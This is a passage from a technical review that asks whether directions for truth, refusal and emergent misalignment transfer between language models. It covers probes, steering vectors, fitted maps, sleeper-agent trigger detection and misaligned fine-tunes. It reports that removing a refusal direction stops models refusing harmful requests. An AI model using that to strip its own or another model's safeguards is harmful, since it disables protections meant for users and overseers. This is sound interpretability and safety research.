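| Cities, affirmative and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, affirmative | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the probes detect more than wording. Probes trained on number comparisons were 97% accurate on translations, although learning which number words go with true comparisons gives a classifier no information about Spanish vocabulary.

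The last row suggests that Marks and Tegmark's finding that the 13-billion-parameter model separates the "larger than" and "smaller than" sets along opposite directions may reflect the numbers in the statements and have little to do with truth. A comparison that begins with a high number is usually true in the "larger than" set and usually false in the "smaller than" set, so a classifier that relies on wording gets the second set entirely wrong. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model did almost the same. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored close to chance, which is poor but better than the 0 that wording alone would have given.

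A low floor from a text classifier doesn't rule out every confound. A better classifier might raise the floor, as Garg acknowledges. True statements also tend to be more likely text than false ones. A classifier trained only on a small dataset can't learn which statements are likely, but every language model does, so a direction for likelihood could be mistaken for a truth direction in all of them.

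### Many vectors with the same effect

A direction that controls the model's behaviour has passed a harder test, but it may not be the one the model itself uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that outputs alone cannot show whether it is.

Their argument applies to small interventions. If we add a small vector v to the activations, the model's scores for the possible next tokens change by approximately Jv, where the matrix J gives the effect of each coordinate on each score. If another vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same effect as v.

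We can see this in the original toy model, where the later layer weighted the two coordinates by (2,5). Adding the concept direction (1,0) raises that layer's input by 2. Adding (0,0.4), which is perpendicular to the concept direction, also raises it by 2. Adding (−4,2) does the same, although it points almost opposite to the concept direction (cosine −0.89). We could not tell which of the three was the concept direction from the later layer's input alone.

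It is less clear how far this applies to real models. They have more possible tokens than coordinates, so there may be no vector with exactly zero effect. J also varies with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of inert directions from how activations varied across 200 prompts, but acknowledge that they did not verify that these directions are inert under J.

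They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts and added a random perpendicular vector to it. Separate classifiers then rated how strongly the trait appeared in the outputs. On average, the extra vector changed the ratings by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which they consider negligible.

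The first principal component is the direction along which the activations varied most. Its cosine with the difference in means ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the two directions' effects on the traits differed by no more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

These experiments support a weaker conclusion than the theory does. The random vectors in the main test had length 1, which may be short compared with the steering vectors. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector. In Qwen, this changed the next-token scores about as much as the steering had, so the outputs were far from identical.

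They emphasise that this change was smaller than the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one. In Qwen, it was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large. But we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 if every direction mattered equally, because swapping a vector for a perpendicular one of the same length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular one. The ratios in Llama were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, so random directions seem to matter less there than the steering direction.

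They also repeated the comparison on prompts with different topics and genres, and the extra vector's effect did not rise sharply. On prompts of the original kind, however, it changed the ratings for truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations, well above the averages in the main test. They attribute these larger changes to noisy classifiers. The study shows, for two models and five traits, that different vectors can produce similar ratings for a trait, even if they don't produce the same text.

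This weakens the inference from the recipe's success to shared representations, and there is similar evidence for refusal. Joad and colleagues found that steering with directions for 11 kinds of refusal had nearly the same effect, although some pairs of directions were almost perpendicular. If many vectors in each model would pass the test, vectors from two models can both pass without corresponding to each other. The activations determine the difference in means, so it isn't a random choice among these vectors. It may well select corresponding directions in different models, but the success of both directions doesn't show that they correspond.

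More varied interventions can narrow the possibilities. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical standards for the field, gives an example in which two components each copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. With one component switched off, the other still produces the correct output, so either could be mistaken for the full explanation. Forcing one component on while the input is off turns the output on, which shows that this component matters too. Similarly, the evidence for a refusal direction is stronger if adding it increases refusals and removing it reduces them than if researchers find only one of these effects.

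### Shifts unrelated to the concept

A contrast vector may also include a difference in how researchers ran the models. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) examines this problem in studies that compare a chat model with its base model to see what safety training changed. If researchers simply subtract the base model's activations on harmful prompts from the chat model's, the result also includes the effect of the chat template, because the chat model normally receives each prompt inside the template and the base model receives plain text.

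Nakamura compared the base and chat versions of three models on 200 harmful requests and 200 benign questions. Even when both versions' prompts used the same template, the dominant direction of change was mostly a shift that affected harmful and benign prompts alike, so it did not recover the refusal direction. To remove this shared shift, Nakamura subtracted the average change on benign prompts from the change on each harmful one, a method called difference-in-differences.

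An invented example shows why subtracting the change on benign prompts helps. Suppose the chat model's activations differ from the base model's by (0,10) on every prompt and by a further (3,0) on harmful ones. The total change on harmful prompts is then (3,10), whose cosine with the refusal shift (3,0) is only 0.29. Subtracting the benign change leaves exactly (3,0). In the real models, the cosines with the refusal direction, averaged over layers, changed similarly.

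| Model | Different formats | Same template | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The original refusal recipe avoids this confound. It compares harmful and harmless prompts in the same model and template, so any shift common to both cancels out.

However, the higher cosines are partly due to arithmetic. The refusal direction is the chat model's average difference between harmful and benign prompts, and the average difference-in-differences is that direction minus the base model's average difference between the same prompts. If the base model didn't distinguish the two sets, the two directions would be identical. That they differ, especially in Qwen, may mean that the refusal direction includes distinctions of topic or phrasing that the model already made before it learned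 to refuse, although variation between individual prompts could also lower the cosine.

Nakamura also found differences between models that a list of successes wouldn't show. Refusal depended on one of the main directions of change between base and chat model in Gemma, about ten in Qwen and about 20 in Llama. The one in Gemma had an average cosine of only 0.39 with the refusal direction the recipe finds, so refusal can depend on a vector that doesn't closely match it.

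### What rediscovery does support

Rediscovery establishes claim 1, that the recipe works in each model. It is also good evidence for claim 2, that each model represents the concept itself, if the direction works on texts unlike those used to find it. For example, the truth probes trained on number comparisons also worked on Spanish translations.

Failures can be more informative than successes. In the illustration above, one failure cancelled out 13 successes. Failures also help rule out cues in the prompts, because every model receives the same text. For example, Bao and colleagues' truth probes generalised to negated statements in some Llama models but not in others, and the wording alone can't explain that difference.

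Researchers can also use tests that a direction is less likely to pass unless it tracks the concept. One way is to use matched prompts, which differ in the concept and as little else as possible. The rewritten prompts in the study by Wang and colleagues could serve this purpose if researchers included them in the training data as harmless examples. Wording-only baselines take even less work, since they need only the texts and labels, not the model.

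Another control is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. Probes can mislead in a similar way, because a network with random weights still passes on a lot of information about its input. The paper compares probes for the sentiment of film reviews trained on BERT, an early language model, with probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the trained model did much better than chance at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than the probes on the random copies.

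The same control can also support a probe's result. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, a probe could explain about 45% of the variation in the location of named places from the input embeddings alone, and 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, so training had contributed to the result. The control supports the truth direction more clearly, since Bao and colleagues' probes were close to chance on a model with random weights.

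If k of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), so a trained network that outscores all 20 random ones has a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05. This control is mainly useful for probes, because an untrained network doesn't refuse anything and so no direction in it could pass the causal test for refusal.

Finally, researchers can set their criteria before seeing the results. The refusal recipe may involve choosing from 160 candidate vectors in one model. If each had an independent 2% chance of passing a check by luck, there would be a 96% chance that at least one passed. Testing the chosen vector on new prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did, protects against this. But that test doesn't help if researchers also adjust the layers, the strength of the intervention or the definition of a refusal after seeing the results in each model. With enough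 adjustments, they would be likely to succeed whether or not the models share representations.

These controls make the recipe less likely to succeed in models that lack the concept. They give much less support to claim 3, that the directions correspond. If two models both represented truth, but in directions that don't correspond, the recipe would still work on both with matched prompts, beat the wording baseline and do better than on their untrained copies. Adding more models wouldn't help, because the recipe never relates one model's activations to another's.

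## Copying a direction between models with a common ancestor

Transfer relates one model to another. In the simplest case, one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, and researchers can copy a vector from the first into the second without using a map to change its coordinates.

### Why the coordinates still match

A fine-tuned model starts with its base model's weights, and therefore with the same axes. Rotating the whole residual stream would leave every output unchanged, so the training objective does not favor rotating it. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only modestly, and the axes stay roughly where they were.

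Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured how closely the activations of base models match those of their descendants. He compared each of four base models with the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and with a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger model. After distillation, the cosine between the two models' activations on the same prompt ranged from 0.79 to 0.96. In models that had only gone through reinforcement learning, it was at least 0.9998.

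Tsatsos then trained probes for harmful requests on the base models and applied them unchanged to the descendants. The prompts came from XSTest, a test set in which harmless requests contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. The table gives the AUROC of each copied probe, with that of the descendant's native probe in brackets. The angles measure how far the difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts had rotated from its direction in the base model.

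| Base model | Base probe on base model | On distilled model | On chat model | Rotation, distilled and chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (0.881) | 0.872 (0.899) | 34.9° and 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (0.930) | 0.925 (0.948) | 35.1° and 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (0.923) | 0.926 (0.951) | 31.2° and 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (0.958) | 0.938 (0.948) | 30.5° and 17.1° |

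Retention was between 92% and 98%, even though some of the directions had rotated by 30° or more. Geometry explains most of this retention. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two equal round Gaussian clouds whose centres are d′ standard deviations apart. The best probe then has an AUROC of Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Along a probe at an angle θ to the best one, the spread is the same but the centres are only d′cos θ standard deviations apart. For θ = 35°, cos θ is 0.82, which would reduce an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.89.

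On the distilled models, the copied probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, somewhat more than the 82 to 86% that the angles predict. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe, where it can't affect the score. He also built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated these by similar amounts, so the change wasn't specific to harmfulness.

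### Inherited, not converged on

A successful copy shows that the base model had a representation and that fine-tuning kept it, but because the two models share a pretraining run, it isn't evidence that separate training runs converge on the same representation. Even if models trained from scratch shared no representations, we would expect a probe to work in a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model it came from. Claim 3, that the directions correspond, is true of such a pair, but the map is the identity, and it works because the models share an ancestor.

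"Sleeper agents" are models that researchers train to misbehave when their input contains a trigger. Tsatsos recounts that MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic found a direction that detected the trigger. It worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals if they had the same base model, but not across base models.

A common ancestor doesn't guarantee that transfer will work either. Tsatsos also describes an earlier test in which sparse autoencoders trained on base models were applied to the chat versions. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85% of the model's prediction performance, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. On the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

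When a direction is copied between related models, a failure is more informative than a success. If a raw vector fails in an unrelated model, the obvious explanation is that the two models use different coordinates. That explanation is much weaker for a base model and its descendant, so a failure suggests that fine-tuning changed the representation or how the model uses it.

### Truth directions survive post-training

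Du and colleagues ran this test for both truth and refusal. For truth, they compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version and with Tulu 3 SFT, which another team made from the same base by supervised fine-tuning alone. They also compared Mistral-7B-v0.3 with its instruction-tuned version.

They used six sets of simple statements. In each model, they computed the difference in means between true and false statements on five sets and tested it on the sixth. The resulting truth directions had high cosine similarity across the three Llama models.

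They then tried the base model's direction in the descendants, both as a probe and as a steering vector. To measure steering, they subtracted the model's probability of answering "false" from its probability of answering "true", and calculated how far the vector moved this difference towards the opposite answer. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model became fully confident in the opposite answer. These are the results in the instruction-tuned Llama.

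| Test statements | Accuracy, native probe | Accuracy, base probe | Steering, native vector | Steering, base vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

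The base vector steered slightly better than the native one on five of the six sets, though differences this small may be noise. In Tulu and Mistral, the two vectors' steering scores differed by at most 0.02. This is evidence for claim 3 and also for claim 4, that the direction plays the same causal role in both models.

It is less clear that the inherited direction represents truth in general. Du and colleagues took it from layer 12 of Llama, where later work found the general truth direction and the negation-dependent one evenly balanced. None of the six sets consists of negated statements, so the results can't show whether the inherited direction is the general one or a mixture of the two.

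### Refusal directions mostly do not carry forward

For refusal, Du and colleagues used the original method and the same numbers of prompts. They added the base model's vector to each descendant to see whether the descendant would refuse harmless prompts, and removed the vector to see whether it would stop refusing harmful ones. They also tested two more pairs, from Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused.

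| Model receiving the vector | Harmless prompts, before | Base vector added | Native vector added | Harmful prompts, before | Base vector removed | Native vector removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1 | 59 | 59 | 21 | 17 | 17 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | 1 | 85 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0 | 8 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 1 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, chat | 3 | 27 | 68 | 85 | 13 | 4 |
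| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 2 | 9 | 75 | 98 | 87 | 0 |

The clearest example of rediscovery without transfer comes from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama. The same recipe produced a vector that induces refusal in each model. The base model's vector raised its refusals from 1% to 59%, and the instruction-tuned model's own vector made it refuse every harmless prompt. But adding the base vector to the instruction-tuned model had almost no effect, with the model refusing only 8% of harmless prompts. A count of the models in which the recipe works would include both, despite this failure to transfer. The two vectors also had a very low cosine, which is more informative here than it would be between unrelated models because these two started with the same axes.

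Results for the other pairs are less uniform. Du and colleagues conclude that transfer fails in Qwen too, but the base vector worked poorly there only when it was added. Removing it reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 85% to 13%, most of the way to the 4% achieved by removing the native vector.

Tulu and the instruction-tuned Llama are separate fine-tunes of the same base model, although Du and colleagues treat Tulu as an intermediate stage of post-training. Adding Tulu's refusal vector to the instruction-tuned model made it refuse 98% of harmless prompts, and removing that vector reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 36%. So the two fine-tunes have related refusal directions, even though the base model's vector is not a good guide to either. Fine-tuning may have strengthened something that the base model represented only weakly, or similar training data may have produced similar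 directions in both.

### Whether the base vector is just a bad estimate

The base Llama refused only 21% of harmful prompts. Perhaps it refused too rarely for the recipe to work well, and the base vector is a poor estimate of a direction the two models do share.

Some evidence supports this. The vector is weak even in its own model, where removing it reduced refusals only from 21% to 17%. The selection step depends on how each candidate changes the model's refusals, so it gets less information when the model seldom refuses. It also selected different token positions in the two models, the fourth from last in the base model and the last in the instruction-tuned one.

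This difference in position may explain much of the low cosine. Tsatsos also computed differences in means between unsafe and safe prompts in these two Llama models, but gave both the same raw text and averaged over the same eight tokens. He found a rotation of 24°, a cosine of about 0.91. He used different prompts and rescaled the coordinates, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the position near the end of a request may mainly carry information about the request, while the last position before the reply may carry more about how the model will respond.

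A bad estimate doesn't fully explain the failed transfers. The labels describe the prompts, not the replies, so each model's averages come from the same number of examples however often it refuses. The base vector is also far from random noise, since it made Tulu refuse 85% of harmless prompts, a higher rate than it caused in the base model. A vector that is too short could fail when researchers add it, but removal depends only on direction, and removing the base vector from the instruction-tuned Llama also had little effect. In Gemma, the selection step chose the same layer and token position in both versions, but transfer still largely failed.

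Another possibility is that the base vector mostly represents harmfulness. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B have separate features for harm and for refusal. Suppressing the harm features suppressed the refusal features at a rate of about 0.5 in both models, compared with 0.05 in Gemma and 0.19 in Llama for random features. The recipe contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones, so in a model that seldom refuses, it would tend to find a direction for harm.

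This fits Tsatsos's result that a probe for harmful requests still works in the instruction-tuned Llama. But if harm features cause refusal, adding a harmfulness vector should produce some refusals, and the base vector produced very few. The base vector may come from a position where the instruction-tuned model no longer uses that information to decide whether to refuse. Du and colleagues could test this by taking both vectors from the same position in the same template and comparing prompts that the base model refused with prompts that it answered.

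### Moving the direction from chat to base

Arditi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between base models' activations and the chat models' refusal directions. They found that these directions are already active in the base models on harmful prompts, but they did not intervene on the base models.

*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane et al., 2024) reports that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B, adding the chat model's refusal vector to the base model raised refusals of harmful requests above 88% and also made the model refuse harmless ones. Removing the vector nearly eliminated the base model's refusals. Du and colleagues later tested the same two base and chat pairs and found that Gemma's base vector has little effect in the chat model, even though the chat vector works in the base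 model.

The results for the third pair, LLaMA 1 7B and its chat version Vicuna, were less clear. Adding the chat model's vector could make the base model refuse, but removing that vector from the base model had little effect. When Kissane and co-authors steered the base model with its own vector, it often refused with a statement that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

The asymmetry can arise because a vector's effect depends on what the receiving model's later layers respond to, which differs between the two models. Suppose that refusal in a base model depends on the sum of two activation coordinates, so its later layers have weights (1,1), and that fine-tuning changes these weights to (0,1) in the chat model. Harmful prompts shift the base model's activations by (3,1) and the chat model's by (0,3), and each model refuses if its weighted sum rises by at least 3.

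| Vector added | Input to base model's later layers | Input to chat model's later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base vector (3,1) | 4, refuses | 1, doesn't refuse |
| Chat vector (0,3) | 3, refuses | 3, refuses |

The axes are the same in both models, and the cosine between the vectors is 0.32. Arditi and colleagues observed that harmful prompts already move the base model a little along the chat vector. The chat vector works in both models, but the base vector works only in the base model. A descendant whose later layers still had the weights (1,1) would respond to both vectors, as Tulu does.

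Du and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry when they copied activations carrying factual knowledge between base and fine-tuned models. Copying from the base model to the fine-tuned one almost always worked, but copying back often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones, which the base model apparently can't use.

Inheritance from the base model doesn't explain how the base model learned to refuse. The Qwen and Gemma models in the 2024 study came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may have included chatbots' refusals. If so, separately trained base models would also have a common source for the behaviour. But chatbots' refusals can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT, refused about half of harmful requests. In a comment on *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, one of its authors added that Pythia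 12B, trained on an older public dataset, refused 13%.

### Directions shared by misaligned fine-tunes

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. In 2025, Soligo and co-authors computed a difference in means from the activations of one such model and tested this direction in other models fine-tuned from the same ancestor on different data.

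*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the results of Soligo and co-authors. The cosines between the fine-tunes' directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction from that model reduced its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models fine-tuned on other data and with other settings eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

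Different datasets led to similar directions, and in that sense these representations are convergent, as Soligo and co-authors called them. But Nadaf points out that every model was fine-tuned from the same released checkpoint, so the convergence was in "a set of updates to a common starting point". The result provides little evidence about whether models with different pretraining would develop matching directions.

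Nadaf also looked for the shared structure before any misaligned fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. From the differences in activations, he computed a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains. The average overlap between domains was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected for random subspaces.

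Nadaf combined these into one subspace and removed it throughout a misaligned fine-tuned model. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This supports inheritance, since fine-tuning seems to have used something the original model already had. However, removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour the data was meant to teach, so the model may need it to play any bad character. Nadaf studied only one model. It had already been instruction-tuned, so he can't say whether pretraining or later training created the subspace.

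Common ancestry also lets researchers compare attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Two fine-tunes of one model have the same heads in the same places, so researchers can match them by location. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked heads by how much they contributed to each fine-tune's misalignment direction and found that three of the top five locations were the same in every fine-tune.

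Directions for other concepts can also still work after misaligned fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original model reduced the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. The paper concludes that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. These results don't establish that, because a vector can point in a somewhat different direction and still work, as Tsatsos's probes did.

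Fine-tunes of the same model don't always share a direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a misalignment direction from a version of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on insecure code and removed it from a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Misalignment increased significantly, but removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. The paper argues that misalignment directions depend on the training data. Both models started with the same axes, so mismatched coordinates are unlikely to explain the failure.

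## Carrying a direction between unrelated models with a fitted map

To move a direction between separately trained models, researchers have to translate it with a map. If the translated vector works, the map may be partly responsible, so it matters how they fitted it.

### The procedure

The first step is to choose a layer in each model. Sadeghi and Becker moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using the layer about 44% of the way through each. Alpman and Altun used the layer 60% of the way through. Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the smaller of two models and picked the layer in the larger one whose activations correlated best with those of the fixed layer, which paired layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) avoids choosing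 a single pair by relating many layers of one model to many layers of the other.

Next, both models process the same anchor texts. Models with different tokenisers split a text in different places, so their tokens may not pair up one to one. Sadeghi and Becker recorded only the activation at the last token, by which point each model has processed the whole text. Their anchors were 6,400 sentences from Wikipedia, each used once in full and once cut off halfway, which gave 12,800 pairs of activations. They kept another 3,200 texts for tuning the map.

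The researchers then fit the map, send the direction through it and rescale the result. Rescaling matters for steering because the typical length of an activation varies greatly between models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, it was about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma, so a vector large enough to transform Llama's output would have almost no effect in Gemma. They therefore scaled each translated vector to length 1 and added it at a fixed multiple of the target activation's length.

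The last step is to test the direction in the target on labelled examples and compare it with the native direction. Sadeghi and Becker again held the side effects on neutral text equal, so that no steering vector could score better just by being stronger. Probes need no rescaling if the measure is AUROC, since multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. A probe with a fixed threshold would need recalibrating.

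### Four ways to relate two models' activations

Let x be the source model's activation on a text and y the target's activation on the same text. An affine map predicts y as Mx + b, where M is a matrix and b a constant vector. Ridge regression chooses M and b to minimise

Σ‖y − Mx − b‖² + α‖M‖²

over the anchor texts. The second term penalises large entries in M, and researchers choose its strength, α, by how well the map predicts texts they left out of the fit.

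An affine map keeps parallel differences parallel. If two pairs of texts have the same difference vector in the source model, their difference vectors will also match each other after mapping to the target model. The map can change lengths and angles.

The penalty also shrinks directions along which the anchors vary little. Suppose the source coordinates are uncorrelated over the anchors, and let s be the sum of one coordinate's squared deviations from its mean. The penalty then multiplies the map's weights on that coordinate by s/(s + α), which is close to zero when s is small compared with α. So the anchors, though unlabeled, need to vary in the concept or in something represented close to it.

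Orthogonal Procrustes is stricter and allows only a rotation, possibly with a reflection. It subtracts each model's average activation, then finds the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises Σ‖y − Qx‖². To compute Q, take the matrix C = Σyxᵀ, which records how each target coordinate varies with each source coordinate. Its singular value decomposition is C = USVᵀ, and dropping the middle factor gives Q = UVᵀ. The map preserves all lengths and angles unless the target has fewer dimensions than the source, in which case it discards some source directions. Alpman and Altun also tried multiplying Q by a single positive number. This improves the fit when one model's activations are larger overall, but leaves the AUROC of every transferred probe unchanged.

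A third method uses tokens as anchors instead of texts. Each model has an unembedding vector for every token in its vocabulary, which it uses to turn the final activation into a score for that token. If two models share a tokeniser, their vectors for the same token form a pair. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) uses 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map from one model's unembedding vectors to the other's by least squares, then applies the map to steering vectors from the middle of the network.

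This assumes that tokens are arranged similarly in both models, and that an alignment that holds at the vocabulary also holds in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues checked the first assumption by computing the cosine between every pair among 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlating the cosines across models. The correlations were high within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, although the larger Llama models, which have separate input embeddings, matched only in their unembedding vectors. The correlations were lower in Gemma 2. Only the steering results can test the second assumption.

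The fourth option replaces each model's coordinates with relative ones. We choose k anchor texts and describe any other text by the cosine between its activation and each anchor's, which gives k numbers in either model, regardless of width. In the rotated toy model from the beginning, the text with the concept had the activation (3,1) before the rotation and (−1,3) after it. Its cosine with the other text is 4/√20, about 0.89, in both versions. A probe that takes these cosines as input can therefore work in both versions without a fitted map. Steering is harder because we have to convert the desired change in the cosines back into a change in the activation.

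| Method | What it is fitted on | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Affine or ridge map | Activations on anchor texts | Parallel differences |
| Procrustes rotation | Activations on anchor texts | Lengths and angles, if the target is wide enough |
| Token map | Unembedding vectors of shared tokens | Parallel differences, as far as the vocabulary determines them |
| Relative coordinates | Nothing, but it needs common anchors | Cosines with the anchors |

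### Steering vectors and probes move by different rules

A steering vector v is a change in an activation. Adding v to the source activation x changes the mapped activation from Mx + b to M(x + v) + b. The constant b cancels in the difference, so the corresponding steering vector in the target model is Mv.

A probe, w, turns an activation into the score w·x. To use it in the target, we need a vector that gives the same score when applied to y. This takes a reverse map, which predicts the source activation from the target's as Ny + c. Substituting gives

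w·x ≈ w·(Ny + c) = (Nᵀw)·y + w·c.

The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The transferred probe is therefore Nᵀw, the source probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map.

The two rules can give quite different vectors. Suppose the map M = diag(2, 0.5) doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The source vector (1, 1) then becomes (2, 0.5) as a steering vector. The reverse map is diag(0.5, 2), so as a probe the same vector becomes (0.5, 2). The two results have a dot product of 2 and each has length √4.25, so their cosine similarity is 2/4.25, or about 0.47.

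Using the wrong rule can reverse a probe's ranking:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source activation | (2,1) | (0,4) |
| Source score from (1,1) | 3 | 4 |
| Target activation | (4,0.5) | (0,2) |
| Target score from (0.5,2), the probe rule | 3 | 4 |
| Target score from (2,0.5), the steering rule | 8.25 | 1 |

If the target model stretches a coordinate, a steering vector needs a larger component along it to have the same effect, while a probe needs a smaller weight on it to return the same score. A rotation doesn't stretch any coordinate, and its inverse is its transpose. The transpose of the reverse map is therefore the original map, so the two rules coincide. For example, a 90-degree rotation sends (1,1) to (−1,1) under either rule.

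With real models, N is usually not the exact inverse of M. No exact inverse exists when the models have different widths. Even with equal widths, the best map for predicting y from x is not the inverse of the best map for predicting x from y unless the fit is perfect. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the two maps separately. Chen and colleagues trained them together and added a penalty when the maps did not undo each other.

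Chen and colleagues used both rules when they transferred sparse autoencoders. They moved the encoder weights through the reverse map, because the encoder reads features from an activation, and the decoder weights through the forward map, because the decoder writes those features back.

Sadeghi and Becker also deliberately used the wrong rule to see how much the rule matters. The table shows retention for truthfulness, where 1 means the transferred direction did as well as the native one.

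| Source and target | Probe, correct rule | Probe, wrong rule | Steering, correct rule | Steering, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.69 | −0.03 |

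The wrong rule ruined probes transferred to Gemma and steering vectors transferred from it. Both failures involve the map that predicts Gemma's activations, as we would expect if those activations are stretched much more unevenly than the other models'. Someone who used the wrong rule might have concluded that Gemma represents truth differently than the other models do.

As a further check, they transferred probes with a Procrustes rotation, for which the correct and incorrect rules give the same result. The rotation did about as well as ridge maps with the correct rule in 10 of 12 cases. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes transferred into Gemma, where retention fell from 0.86 to 0.57 and from 0.91 to 0.76.

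The rules also suggest that the token map may not suit steering vectors. Unembedding vectors read from the final activation, so if M relates two models' activations, we would expect the rule for probes to relate their unembedding vectors. Lee and colleagues applied the resulting map to steering vectors. This is harmless if the models differ roughly by a rotation, but it could fail between models related like Gemma and Llama above, even if both represent the concept in the same way.

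### How much of a success the map can supply

If there are no more anchors than source dimensions, a linear map can generally fit any target activations exactly, including random noise. For each target coordinate, the map has one adjustable number per source dimension and must satisfy one equation per anchor. With two source dimensions and the anchors (1,0) and (0,1), for instance, we could make any two target vectors the columns of M.

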